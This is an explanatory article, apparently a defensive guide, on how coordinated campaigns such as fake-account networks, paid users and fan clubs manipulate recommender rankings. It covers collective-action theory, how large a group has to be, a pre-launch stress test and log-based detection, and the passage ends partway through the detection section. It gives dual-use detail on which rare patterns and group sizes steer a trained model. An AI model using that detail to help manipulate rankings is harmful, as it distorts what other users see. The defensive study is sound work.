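# Defending recommendation rankings against coordinated user campaigns

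## How recommendation rankings learn from users, and who organises to move them

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items, such as videos, songs, posts or products, for each user. It works mostly from records of what people clicked, finished, bought, rated or skipped. Social networks, streaming services and online shops hold far more items than anyone could browse, so they rely on recommender systems. When a ranking learns from what people do, users who act on a shared plan can change what everyone else sees. Such an effort is a coordinated campaign, and the accounts taking part are its collective.

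### From a click to a feed and back

The cycle begins when the system logs signals, which are the recorded user actions that the ranking uses, such as liking a song, watching half a video or pressing "not interested". Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, distinguish explicit feedback, such as ratings and tags, from feedback the system infers as people browse, link or buy. The operator uses the logged signals to train a model that predicts what a given user would do with a given item, such as how likely they are to click on it or watch it to the end.

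When someone opens the app, running that model on every item in the catalogue would take too long, so a faster, cruder step first picks perhaps a few hundred candidates. The model scores those. The system then sorts them by score, usually applies some extra rules (such as not showing five posts in a row from one account), and displays the top of the list. It logs the user's reactions for the next round of training.

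That last step creates a feedback loop. People can only click on what they see, so an item that rises collects more signals, which can make it rise further. An early push from a campaign may therefore keep affecting the ranking after the members have stopped, because ordinary users are now responding to the items it promoted.

The loop also makes the damage hard to measure. Gambardella, State and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and Quantifying Malicious Activity with Simulation-based Inference*, argue that adding up the direct effects of known malicious users is not enough, because measuring the damage requires estimating how the ranking would have turned out without them. They built a small simulated film site that recommends films by mean rating, ran it with and without the malicious users' ratings, and measured how much the results differed. The same number of malicious users had the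 most effect when they boosted the same film. When they picked scattered targets, they worked against each other. This toy model has no personalisation, but it isolates the effect of coordination.

### How one user's taste reaches another user's feed

The classic way to turn a log into predictions is collaborative filtering, which predicts one user's taste from the records of similar users. Take four people and four videos, where Ana has not yet seen the documentary:

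| | Jazz concert | Cooking lesson | Football highlights | Space documentary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | like | like | dislike | ? |
| Ben | like | like | dislike | like |
| Chloe | like | dislike | dislike | dislike |
| Dev | dislike | dislike | like | dislike |

A simple measure of similarity takes the videos two people have both judged, counts the agreements, subtracts the disagreements, and divides by the number of videos. Ana and Ben agree on all three, which gives 1. Ana and Chloe agree on two and disagree on one, which gives 1/3. Ana and Dev disagree every time, which gives −1. Now count a like as +1 and a dislike as −1, and average the other three people's votes on the documentary, weighted by their similarity to Ana:

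(1 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) + (−1) × (−1)) ÷ (1 + 1/3 + 1) = 0.71

The result is well above zero, so the documentary goes into Ana's feed. Dev's dislike raises the prediction because Dev's taste is the reverse of Ana's. If Ben then changes his like to a dislike, the prediction falls to −0.14 and the documentary drops out of Ana's feed, even though Ana has done nothing. Modern systems replace this vote-counting with models trained on data from millions of users, but a user's recommendations still depend on what strangers do.

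False profiles work because the formula gives more weight to users with similar ratings, whether those ratings are real or invented. Adding one invented user to the original table, who agrees with Ana on the first three videos and dislikes the documentary, lowers the prediction from 0.71 to 0.20. A second such user lowers it to −0.08. Adding false user profiles or ratings to promote or demote chosen items is called shilling. A fake account, or sybil, is one of several accounts that a single person or organisation controls and presents as separate users.

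Manipulation of this kind is older than social media. Gambardella and colleagues trace it to web search in the 1990s, when site owners linked pages to each other in rings to make them look popular. Google's PageRank algorithm protected against the simplest rings by defining popularity recursively, and an industry then grew up around getting past it. Researchers began studying similar attacks on collaborative filtering soon afterwards. O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre published "Promoting recommendations: an attack on collaborative filtering" in 2002, and Lam and Riedl published "Shilling recommender systems for fun and profit" in 2004. Resnick and Sami cite both papers as showing that the collaborative filters then in use were vulnerable. From 2005, a series of papers tried to separate attack profiles from honest ones. All of this work assumed an attacker with invented users, which is only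 part of the problem.

### Measuring a ranked list

Measuring how much a campaign damaged a ranking requires a score for the ranking's quality. A common choice is nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which measures how well a list places relevant items near the top, on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula divides each item's relevance value by the base-2 logarithm of one more than its position, so first place counts in full, second place at 0.63 and third place at 0.5. It then adds up the results and divides the sum by the total that the best possible order would give.

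Suppose a listener would love song A (relevance 2), quite like song B (relevance 1) and have no interest in song C (relevance 0).

| Order shown | Discounted total | nDCG |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2.63 | 1.00 |
| A, C, B | 2.50 | 0.95 |
| C, A, B | 1.76 | 0.67 |

A campaign that lifts song C from third place to second lowers the ranking's score for this listener by 0.05, and one that lifts it to first lowers the score by 0.33. The worst possible order of these three songs still scores 0.62, so a drop that looks modest can cover most of the possible range. A manipulated list can also score very well if the relevance values come from clicks that the campaign has contaminated.

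### Who organises

Most campaigns can be classified by whether the accounts are real and whether the preferences they express are sincere. Gambardella and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, defining malicious users as those who misrepresent their identity or motives for strategic gain. Sincere campaigns by real people can be further divided into those that boost an item and those that attack one, because the two tend to use different signals.

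| Campaign | Real accounts? | Sincere preference? | Documented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of fake accounts | No | No | Matryoshka on X, 2026 |
| Paid real users | Yes | No | Bought votes on Digg, 2007 |
| Fans or activists boosting something they support | Yes | Yes | Pop fans on Weibo and other platforms, 2021–2023 |
| Group attacking something it opposes | Yes | Yes | The "idiot" image search, 2018 |

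**Fake accounts.** Matryoshka is a Russian influence operation that spreads fabricated news videos through fake profiles posing as ordinary people, independent media outlets or think tanks. In September 2026, it began posting videos on X in which celebrities appeared to urge Americans to vote against Democrats, according to The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026). Bloomberg looked at the view counts on Russian bots' posts in October. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reports Bloomberg's findings that a clip could reach up to 200,000 views in its first hour, after which the count stopped rising, and that the posts drew almost no likes or reposts.

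Figures from August fit that pattern. Nazari and Smirnova, in *Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X*, found that individual Matryoshka posts about the Swedish election had 133,000 to 211,000 views but 263 to 397 reposts. One set of accounts published the videos and another set liked, reposted and generated views, often going dormant after a single item. The researchers attribute a substantial share of the reach to this activity. Bernhard (2026), in *Einflussnahme auf Landtagswahlen*, an investigation for the German newsroom CORRECTIV, concluded that the network reaches hardly anyone directly and probably wants journalists to bring its fakes an audience by reporting on them.

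So the bots changed a public counter, but none of these figures shows that they changed X's recommendations. High posting volume doesn't establish this either. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) describes another Russian network, Doppelgänger, whose thousand or more amplifier accounts produced an estimated 150,000 quote-posts in three days of October but little authentic engagement. Alliance4Europe's *Hungarian elections report CIB Network* (2026) comes closest to a claim about ranking. It describes a fake network that followed small, polarising accounts in bulk and so inflated their apparent popularity. This may have led X's recommender to show those accounts more widely, but the report offers that only as a possibility.

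**Paid real users.** Digg was a site that ranked news articles by its readers' votes. Resnick and Sami, citing a *Wired* article, report that by 2007 a side market let anyone pay to have a section of the users rate an article highly. The voters were real people using their own accounts, so a check on whether an account belonged to a real person would not have caught them.

Influence operations now buy from a similar market. In NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026), Darren Linvill of Clemson University describes Russian operations that spread false claims through state media, automated accounts and, increasingly, paid influencers who already belong to the audience they address. In one October case, 15 suspected bots shared a fabricated video at once, and three accounts with large followings posted it about 12 hours later. The video had roughly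 857,000 views within a day of its release. One of the three accounts had advertised for paid partnerships on X, but nobody has shown that anyone was paid to post this video.

**Fans and activists.** Pop fans run the largest campaigns that researchers have watched from the inside. For *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2025), Xiao, Zheng and colleagues spent two years with 43 organisers from 12 Chinese fan clubs, sitting in on planning and doing the daily tasks alongside ordinary members. The organisers want visibility for a singer or actor because they believe brands and television producers hire partly based on social media numbers.

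Organisers have no access to any platform's code, so they work by trial and error. An organiser typically collects the tutorials that rival fan groups publish, tries a version with their own members, and checks whether the group's comments and topics rise above those of other groups. Occasionally, an organiser gets inside help. One heard from a fan employed at Weibo's parent company which posts within a topic mattered most for the trending list, rewrote the tutorial, and declared it a success when the next topic trended for about two hours. This was weak evidence because it came from one trial with no comparison. Some of the resulting beliefs are plainly unreliable. Fans of the video site Bilibili, for example, shared a rule that 100,000 plays in a day would put a video on the trending list, but then saw some videos miss the list with more plays and others reach it with fewer.

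Most of the organisers' work is teaching members the method. They reduce it to a few pictures because members skip anything long, and they find that more members take part when less effort is needed. One organiser described the job as having to "enable the foolish to learn while motivating the lazy to act". Organisers also use guilt, telling members that the idol has nobody else. Some clubs consider a member's participation record when giving out perks such as priority access to concert tickets.

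Organisers estimate that about 10% of a club's followers join in simple daily tasks such as liking and sharing, 3% to 5% join in anything complicated, and as many as 20% take part for an album release or a major award. Xiao and colleagues stress that these estimates are subjective. At the 10% rate, a club with 500,000 followers would have 50,000 people taking part on an ordinary day. Platforms have responded to such campaigns. In December 2020 Weibo moved entertainment into a separate trending section so that fans would stop crowding out news, and in 2023 the South Korean music service Melon stopped counting muted plays, which fans had used to push songs up its chart.

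When fans play a song on mute, their preference for it is sincere, but the plays are a false signal because nobody is listening. Some fans also register several accounts to get around a limit of one action per user, which makes those accounts sybils. Conversely, one organiser told the researchers that Weibo can mistake dense replies from ordinary fans for bot activity and push them to the bottom of the comments.

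**Attacks on something a group opposes.** In 2018 activists on Reddit organised mass upvotes for posts that tied Donald Trump to the word "idiot", and Google's image search began returning his picture for that word. Xiao and colleagues mention the episode as a precedent for what the fans did. Because the activists acted on one site to change the ranking on another, Google could not have detected the campaign by looking only at its own users' accounts. Review bombing, a burst of negative reviews organised to lower an item's score, is more familiar and has happened often on the game shop Steam.

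### What platforms mean by coordinated inauthentic behaviour

Coordinated inauthentic behaviour, the term platforms use most often for organised manipulation, covers much less than this. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy covers deception by "a network of inauthentic assets controlled by the same individual or individuals", meant to mislead the company or its users or to evade enforcement. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is the more serious form, in which hostile actors use false identities to run a sophisticated operation. In *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, Gleicher (2019), then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, wrote that the company had removed more than 50 such networks in the previous year.

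Networks of fake accounts fit the definition exactly. Fans and hostile groups fall outside it because they use their own accounts and mean what they express. Paid real users mostly fall outside it too, because the buyer directs them but does not control their accounts, and the accounts are in their real names. They do fit the definition if the buyer gives them false identities to use.

Facebook acknowledged part of the gap in September 2021. Nation Thailand's *Facebook announces new policy against coordinated social harm* (2021) reports a rule for groups that coordinate to spread misinformation, hate and "social harm" without breaking the ban on inauthentic content. The company immediately used it to shut down large parts of a German network that promoted the Querdenken conspiracy theory. The new rule is harder to apply. Meta can enforce the inauthenticity policy whatever a network says,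 because the false identities are the offence, but when the people are real it has to decide whether what they are doing is harmful. A fan club pushing a singer up a chart would probably break neither rule but still change what millions of others see.

An operator therefore needs more than a team that hunts fake accounts. It has to anticipate campaigns by estimating how far a group of a given size could move the ranking, and the fan clubs' turnout gives some idea of the sizes to plan for. It also has to detect organised activity in its logs, although some will escape. When the single malicious user in Gambardella and colleagues' simulation disguised its ratings, their method gave an 85% probability that there was no malicious user. Finally, the operator has to limit how far any account or group can shift the results. This helps even against campaigns that nobody has spotted, but it also reduces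 the influence of honest users with something useful to add. Resnick and Sami give the extreme case of a recommender that ignores every rating and picks at random, which makes it impossible to manipulate but gives nobody a reason to use it.

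## Estimating in advance what an organised group could do

Before a ranking goes live, its operator can estimate how many people would have to act together to change what everyone else sees. Theorists have done this for idealised systems, and researchers have tested it on a model that a large streaming service has used. The answers vary so much between systems that each operator has to test its own system.

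### How large the group has to be

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, set out the model that most later work builds on. A company trains a classifier, which is software that assigns a label to each input, on one record per person. Each record pairs some features x with a label y. On a video site, the features might describe the viewer and the video, and the label might be "watched to the end". A share α of the people form a collective and edit their records by a common rule. The company trains on the mixture

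P = αP* + (1 − α)P₀

where P₀ stands for the ordinary records and P* for the edited ones.

Suppose the group wants the system to link some pattern to a target label, so that anything carrying the pattern counts as high quality. Each member works the pattern into their features and attaches the target label. (Hardt and colleagues call the pattern a signal, a narrower use of the word than the recorded user actions described earlier.) Success, S(α), is the probability that the trained system gives the target label to a randomly chosen input once someone adds the pattern to it. If the system learns its training data perfectly, success has a guaranteed minimum:

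S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × Δ × ξ

The fraction (1 − α)/α is the number of ordinary records for every edited one, and ξ (xi) is the share of ordinary records that already carry the pattern. Δ measures how strongly those records favour some other label, as the largest gap, over all inputs with the pattern, between the probability of the most likely label and that of the target. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives a simpler version with Δ set to its maximum of 1. The guarantee is weaker for a system that learns imperfectly, and Hardt and colleagues corrected the size of that penalty in a 2024 revision.

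In the proof, the system assigns each input with the pattern the label that has the most records there. The collective loses an input x only if its own records there, αP*(x), do not exceed a rival label's lead among ordinary records, which is at most (1 − α)ΔP₀(x). Summing P*(x) over every input the collective loses therefore gives at most ((1 − α)/α)Δξ.

Turning the formula round gives the group size that guarantees a chosen level of success. For 90% success with Δ = 1:

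| Ordinary records that carry the pattern | Collective that guarantees 90% success |
|---|---|
| 5% | 33% |
| 1% | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.99% |
| 0.01% | 0.10% |

An organised group can control what a recommender learns about rare patterns much more easily than common ones, because ordinary users supply almost no data to counter the group's. Recommenders have many rare patterns, including those involving new items and niche topics.

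Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform, using a language model that tags each résumé with IT skills. Across more than 2,000 training runs, groups that controlled both the text and the labels could steer the model with fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés. Groups that could change only the text needed about 10% of the résumés in the target category, and even then did not reliably control the model's first choice. These text-only groups did much better when the researchers scrambled some of the labels, which weakened the competing evidence. More thorough training also helped the groups because it made the model fit its data more closely. Users of a recommender usually choose both the item and what they do with it, so the more worrying result, for groups that controlled both text and labels, is the relevant one for a ranking.

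The same paper considers when people would bother to join. Suppose each member gives up c to take part, and someone who stays out still enjoys a fraction γ of the benefit. Joining is worthwhile only if S(α) is greater than c/(1 − γ). A fan who does nothing enjoys a singer's chart success almost as much as one who worked for it, so γ is close to 1 and the condition is hard to meet. That would explain why the Chinese fan clubs offer ticket perks and use guilt. The condition also means an operator can discourage campaigns by making participation more tedious.

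### A test on a playlist recommender

In the résumé experiment, the pattern appears in the very inputs the group wants to influence. A campaign to promote a song has to reach listeners whose playlists it does not control. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, tested this case on a model that the streaming service Deezer has deployed to all its users. The model extends a playlist by predicting which songs should come next. They trained it on the Spotify Million Playlist Dataset, which contains a million playlists that US users made between 2010 and 2017. In each trial, a randomly chosen group of playlist owners added one new song to their playlists. The researchers then measured amplification:

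Amp(α) = (S(α) − S(0))/α

S(α) is the share of test playlists for which the model recommends the song, and α is the share of playlists the group edited. S(0) is zero because the song was new. An amplification of 1 means the model recommends the song exactly as often as the group added it.

The paper's introduction reports that groups controlling as few as 60 playlists achieved an amplification of up to 25. In the detailed results, the 25-fold figure occurs at 0.025% of playlists, or about 250, so the full effect may have required a group nearer that size. At that level, the song received 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often in the training data. The model almost never recommends ordinary rare songs, and it gives 80% of its recommendations to 10% of artists.

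Small groups had an effect when their members coordinated to place the song where the model had little other evidence about what should follow, another case of the rare-pattern effect. Groups that placed it at random positions had to be larger to have any effect, and most fixed positions had none. The last column below multiplies the coordinated group's amplification by its size.

| Share of playlists edited | Amplification, coordinated | Amplification, random position | Test playlists recommended the song (coordinated) |
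|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (about 200) | 22.8 | 0.0 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% (about 1,000) | 16.4 | 3.4 | 1.6% |
| 0.2% (about 2,000) | 10.7 | 4.3 | 2.1% |

As the group grows, amplification falls but total reach rises. With a different placement method, a group with 2% of the playlists still achieved an amplification of about 10, so the model recommended the song for roughly a fifth of all test playlists. An operator that tracked only amplification would rank that campaign below campaigns by tiny groups.

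Keeping the model secret would not have helped much, because the groups only needed to know roughly how popular each song was, and they could get most of that information from public play counts. A group with 1% of the playlists still got over 85% of the amplification it would have had with perfect information, even when it used play counts from 2024, at least seven years newer than the playlists.

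The group's campaign did little harm to other listeners. Even when a group controlled more than 3% of playlists, its song displaced a relevant one in fewer than 15% of the cases where the model recommended it. The displaced songs came from artists at every level of popularity, and no single competitor suffered badly. Because so few relevant songs are displaced, standard accuracy measures such as nDCG barely change, and a team that checks only accuracy before a launch would miss the model's weakness to organised groups.

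### Groups that forecast their own success

Hardt and colleagues' bound depends on facts about the whole population that a group cannot normally see. In *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) showed that members can estimate those facts by pooling their own records. The group can then calculate a guaranteed minimum level of success before anyone changes anything, which matters if taking part is risky.

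Any such estimate carries a margin of error. With n members and a failure probability of δ, Gauthier and colleagues use

R = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

The margin shrinks as the number of members grows, whatever share of the platform they make up. One per cent of a platform with 100,000 users is 1,000 people, and with δ = 0.05 their margin is 3.9 percentage points. One per cent of 10 million is 100,000 people, and the margin falls to 0.39 points. Gauthier and colleagues therefore argue that larger platforms may be more exposed. But for promotion, the extra data only improves the forecast, because the best strategy is the same whatever the data shows. It matters more for suppression, where the group has to estimate which rival label to support. It is also harder to recruit the same share of users on a larger platform.

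In a simulated car-review platform with a million users, a group needed just under 5% of users to attach the rating "Poor" to certain SUVs, and about 3% to stop the platform from rating them "Excellent". The formula's estimate was about 10% in both cases. All these bounds describe the least that a group could achieve. An operator that treated 10% as a safe limit would have overestimated the number of users needed by a factor of two or three. Gauthier and colleagues note that upper bounds, which would be more useful for defence, are often trivial.

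The theory also predicts that success rises in steps as the group grows, because each feature value has its own resistance and the group captures that value all at once when it becomes large enough. A test that tries only a few group sizes could stop just below a step and miss the jump in success.

### Careless members and rival groups

Real groups make mistakes. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, extended the bound to a collective in which a share α₁ of users follow the plan and a share α₂ get it wrong:

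S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α₁ − α₂)/α₁) × Δ × ξ − (α₂/α₁) × Δ₂ × ξ₂

The last term, which is new, grows when the mistaken records still carry the intended pattern (ξ₂) but point to a different label (Δ₂). In a repeat of the résumé experiment, a group with 0.5% of the data fell from nearly 100% success to under 60% when many members got both the text and the label wrong. A group half that size with 10% of its members in error did better than the larger group with 40% in error. The smaller group had fewer people following the instructions correctly (0.225% of the data against 0.3%), so the mistakes did harm beyond reducing the number of correct records. Preventing mistakes therefore matters, and the fan organisers already try to do so by reducing their instructions to a few pictures, so an operator should not assume that amateurs will be sloppy.

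Several groups may also act at once. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) modelled M groups of equal size that make up a combined share A of the data. Let p be how heavily each group concentrates on a given pattern and κ the resistance from everyone else, including estimation error. If all the groups want the same label, they have a guarantee when A × p > κ, as a single large group would. If their aims are unrelated, each needs (A/M) × p > κ. If they want different labels for the same pattern, none has a guarantee. For the purposes of the guarantee, four groups with 1% each could therefore count as 4%, 1% or nothing. The bound held in all 60 tests with one standard type of classifier, and failed in 2 of 60 with a simpler type that fitted the data poorly.

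Groups can also interfere with each other by accident. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), Karan, Vincent and colleagues gave two groups different marks and different targets in the résumé task, and found that both could still become less effective. The model's software treated the two marks as identical. In the worst cases, a group's success rate fell from nearly 100% when it acted alone to about 25%. The researchers also tested a film recommender, where groups of 10 to 50 users changed their ratings. Two promoting groups helped each other, as did two demoting groups, but a promoting group and a demoting group interfered with each other even when their members had very different tastes. Group size mattered more than how similar the members were.

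In the film experiment, demoting films seemed easier than promoting them. Battiloro and colleagues expect the opposite, because a promoter can pick a rare pattern while a suppressor has to overcome everyone who supports the existing association. Karan and colleagues suggest that a small push is enough to knock a film out of a top-ten list when many others could take its place. An operator should test both promotion and demotion. It should also test each group alone, since a rival group's presence can hide how much a group could do.

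### Simulating a whole campaign

The playlist experiment trains the model only once, so it leaves out the feedback loop of a live platform. To include that loop, Mehta, State and colleagues (2022) built a simulation of Reddit in *Estimating the Impact of Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on Content Recommendations*. They used millions of real posts to set how often simulated users post and comment, and in which communities. Each user browses a feed sorted by one of Reddit's publicly described ranking methods, then votes, comments, posts or does nothing. Some accounts instead follow an agenda and push content outside their normal interests.

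The researchers run the simulation with and without these accounts, as Gambardella and colleagues did for their film site. They compare the variety of recommended content and the promoted material's share of views and engagement. They designed the simulation for brigading, in which members of one community vote down another's comments, and for influence operations run through puppet accounts. The workshop paper reports preliminary results for brigading only, so it is mainly useful to an operator as a simulation design.

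*CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026) applies a similar design to news, film and music data. Its main measure is the share of ordinary users' recommendation slots that the campaign's items occupy, minus the share in a matched run without the campaign. Those items were present in both runs, so the difference reflects the campaign's activity. The difference was close to zero when recommendations were random, but when items were ranked by popularity it was 14 percentage points on the film data and 47 on the music data.

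Li and colleagues also tested a more modern recommender, which learns from the network of links between users and films. They injected false profiles at rates from 5% to 30%, in steps of five points. The profiles had no measurable effect up to 15% and a tiny one at 20%. At 25%, the promoted film gained about 3.5 points, whether it was obscure or popular. Li and colleagues warn against treating 25% as a general threshold, since they tried only one type of profile and one retraining schedule. The playlist model was manipulated at about a thousandth of that level. The two experiments measure different things, but the gap is large enough to show why it is dangerous to apply one system's threshold to another.

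### A stress test before launch

An operator can combine these methods into a procedure to run before it launches a new ranking or starts using a new signal.

1. **List the signals.** Include those that reach the ranking only through training data, such as playlist edits, and negative ones such as "not interested" presses. For each signal, find the places where ordinary data is thinnest, because the theory predicts the most trouble there.

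2. **Price each signal.** Estimate what a thousand actions would cost in volunteers' time, payments to real users or fake accounts. Li and colleagues divide the extra exposure a campaign gains by the number of actions it took, but this treats every action as equally expensive. An operator should weight them by cost. It also needs to know how many people might turn up. On a platform with 100 million accounts, the fan organisers' turnout estimates for a club of 500,000 come to 0.05% of accounts for a simple task and 0.015% to 0.025% for a complicated one.

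3. **Simulate groups of increasing size.** Take a copy of the logs, choose some accounts, rewrite their records according to a plan, and retrain the model. Compare the result with a model trained on the untouched logs. Use many closely spaced sizes, because the effect may arrive in steps, and repeat each run with different random choices of members. Include a group that performs the same number of actions without coordinating, to separate the effect of coordination from that of volume. Then vary the aim (promotion or demotion) and the error rate. Run several rounds of retraining with simulated reactions to see whether the effect grows or fades.

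4. **Measure the gain and the loss.** Record amplification, total reach among people outside the group, and exposure gained per unit of cost. For everyone else, record the change in nDCG, scored against data from before the simulated campaign, and check which items lost their places. An average can hide heavy losses for a few small creators.

5. **Set a limit for launch.** Choose the largest group worth planning for and the most reach it may have. Suppose the operator decides that 0.025% of accounts must not be able to put an unknown item into more than 0.25% of other people's recommendations. This allows an amplification of at most 10, so the playlist model, at about 25, would fail. The operator would then reduce the weight of the signal or limit each account's influence, and run the test again.

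The research contains no standard figure for the limit, and the right one depends on what is at stake. A music service can tolerate more manipulation than a news feed during an election. The unit may also differ between systems. For X's Community Notes, where users rate corrections to posts, a more natural measure is the number of ratings needed to change a note's status. The operator should write the limit down before seeing the results, because a team about to launch has an incentive to judge them acceptable.

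### The legal duty in the European Union

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, makes part of this compulsory for platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of their services. They must do this at least once a year, and also before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The article names four areas:

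- the spread of illegal content
- effects on fundamental rights
- effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- effects on gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

The assessment has to consider how recommender systems influence these risks and analyse the part played by intentional manipulation, including "inauthentic use or automated exploitation of the service". The word "including" means the analysis can also cover campaigns by real people using their own accounts, which platforms' rules on coordinated inauthentic behaviour mostly don't cover. Operators must keep the supporting documents for at least three years.

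Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks identified in the assessment, with particular attention to how those measures affect fundamental rights. The possible measures it lists include testing and adapting recommender systems. A stress test fits both articles well, but neither prescribes one or sets a numerical limit. The duty also covers fewer campaigns than the procedure above, because a campaign that only raises a pop song's ranking would rarely create a systemic risk. The Commission has already opened proceedings against TikTok over its handling of manipulation risks around elections.

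### What an offline test misses

Logged data records only how people reacted to the old ranking, so anyone testing how they would react to an item they'd see only because of a campaign has to invent those reactions. Li and colleagues say that their simulated users are not calibrated to real behaviour, so they put more trust in what the system shows people than in what the simulated users do next. An operator should do the same, and treat forecasts of how users' reactions would amplify a campaign as rough.

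Most of these studies also choose the group's members at random. Real members have tastes in common, and Gauthier and colleagues point out that people who campaign against SUVs probably own fewer of them. Battiloro and colleagues show that their guarantee still holds if members differ from the population, with a penalty proportional to the difference. That penalty applies to what the group can be sure of, so an operator can't use it to predict whether a real fan club would do better or worse than a random sample. Testing groups drawn from clusters of similar users would give some idea.

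A simulation also tries only the plans its designers thought of. The simulated group usually keeps to one plan, whereas fan organisers adapt by trial and error. A simulation that rewrites the operator's own logs misses campaigns that act on another site, like the one behind the "idiot" image search. A ranking that passes the test has therefore withstood only the campaigns the operator imagined, and a real campaign may succeed with fewer people.

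## Detecting coordinated activity in behaviour logs

Once the ranking is live, the operator also has to look for coordinated activity in its logs. Most detection methods look for agreement between accounts that would be improbable if they were acting independently. For example, three hundred accounts that like the same five obscure songs in the same five hours are suspicious, even though any one of those likes would look normal on its own.

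### From a log to a suspicious group

Each line of a behaviour log records an account, an item, an action and a time. In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025) use similar records to identify groups of suspicious accounts, following steps that an operator could copy.

The first step is to decide what counts as accounts doing the same thing. It could mean liking the same item within the same hour. On TikTok, the researchers used posting within the same five minutes, using the same hashtags in the same order, and linking to the same website. They then connected every account to every action it took.

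The next step gives rare actions more weight, because two people who both liked a worldwide hit have shown almost nothing about each other. A common weight is the logarithm of the total number of accounts divided by the number that took the action. Cosine similarity then compares two accounts, u and v:

sim(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ ÷ (√Σuᵢ² × √Σvᵢ²)

Here uᵢ is the weight of action i if account u took it, and 0 otherwise. The result is 1 for two accounts with identical records and 0 for two with no actions in common.

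This example uses five accounts on a platform with a million users. The weights use base-10 logarithms, but the base does not affect the final similarity.

| Like, by hour | Accounts that did it | Weight | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit song, Monday 9 a.m. | 100,000 | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| News clip, Monday noon | 100,000 | 1 | yes | | | yes | yes |
| Obscure song 1, Monday 8 p.m. | 10 | 5 | yes | yes | yes | | |
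| Obscure song 2, Tuesday 8 p.m. | 10 | 5 | yes | yes | yes | | |
| Cooking video, Tuesday 6 p.m. | 1,000 | 3 | | | yes | yes | |
| Football clip, Wednesday 9 p.m. | 1,000 | 3 | | | | | yes |

A and C share the hit and both obscure songs, so their similarity is (1 + 25 + 25) ÷ (√52 × √60) = 0.91. The next table shows the effect of the weights.

| Pair | Similarity without weights | Similarity with weights |
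|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| B and C | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| A and C | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| D and E | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| C and D | 0.58 | 0.39 |

Without weights, D and E look almost as close as A and C, although D and E share only two very popular items. With weights and a cutoff of 0.8, only the links between A, B and C remain.

Some agreement between accounts happens by chance, so the operator needs a baseline. A week has 2,016 five-minute windows. Two unconnected accounts that are each active in 5% of them will coincide about five times (2,016 × 0.05 × 0.05), so five shared windows aren't evidence of coordination, but forty would be odd. People also sleep at night and scroll at lunchtime, which raises the number of coincidences expected by chance. Shuffling the real timestamps within each hour of the day gives a fairer baseline.

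Detectors also need to correct for very active accounts. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested detectors on Telegram news channels and found that raw counts of matching posts ranked large, ordinary channels above the campaign's channels, because channels that cover the same events inevitably publish many similar posts. They fixed this by dividing each pair's count by √(nᵢnⱼ), where nᵢ and nⱼ are the numbers of posts the two channels published.

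The last automatic step extracts densely linked groups of accounts. Luceri and colleagues score each account by eigenvector centrality, which is high for an account with strong links to other high-scoring accounts, and keep the top 2%. For synchronised posting, they first keep only the 0.5% of links with the highest similarity. A percentile cutoff always flags some accounts, even on a platform with no campaigns, so people then have to review the groups for evidence of a common source, such as matching usernames, profile pictures or websites. The same kind of network can expose cliques of raters in Community Notes.

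### What the method found on TikTok

Luceri and colleagues applied these steps to about 793,000 videos on the 2024 US presidential election, posted by 238,000 users that August and September. They found 68 accounts in the August data through matching hashtags, all with usernames that began with one candidate's name. The accounts posted one after another, less than five minutes apart, and their videos all had the same watermark. More than a third of the videos used synthetic voices.

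A search for synchronised posting found four groups in August. One promoted a film about a candidate, and another imitated news outlets. The other two were commercial. One sold merchandise to supporters of both parties, and the other used accounts that resembled a popular one to repost stock-market videos.

Other signals failed to identify coordination. When the researchers compared what people said in their videos, the network stayed dense however strictly they pruned it, because many users had reused the same clips of rallies and speeches. Similar comments mostly came from people reacting to the same news video. Accounts that replied to the same users were committed partisans who showed no sign of shared timing or material.

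*Detecting Coordinated Behaviour on Video-First Platforms* (2025) describes a similar problem in TikTok posts about the European Parliament elections in Germany. Its method found suspicious clusters, including accounts that posed as news outlets, but the larger networks came from similarities that TikTok itself encourages. A video platform therefore needs a separate baseline for each signal.

Neither study can give an error rate, because nobody outside the groups knows who was coordinating. Luceri and colleagues set strict thresholds to avoid accusing ordinary users, and described their result as a lower bound. Both studies were also limited to data that outsiders can collect, whereas an operator can run the same steps on likes, plays and "not interested" presses, which affect a ranking more directly than hashtags do.

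### Synchrony and dense blocks

*CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes Facebook's use of this approach. The system searched for at least n users who had all liked the same m pages, with the likes for each page falling inside a short window. The windows for different pages could be far apart.

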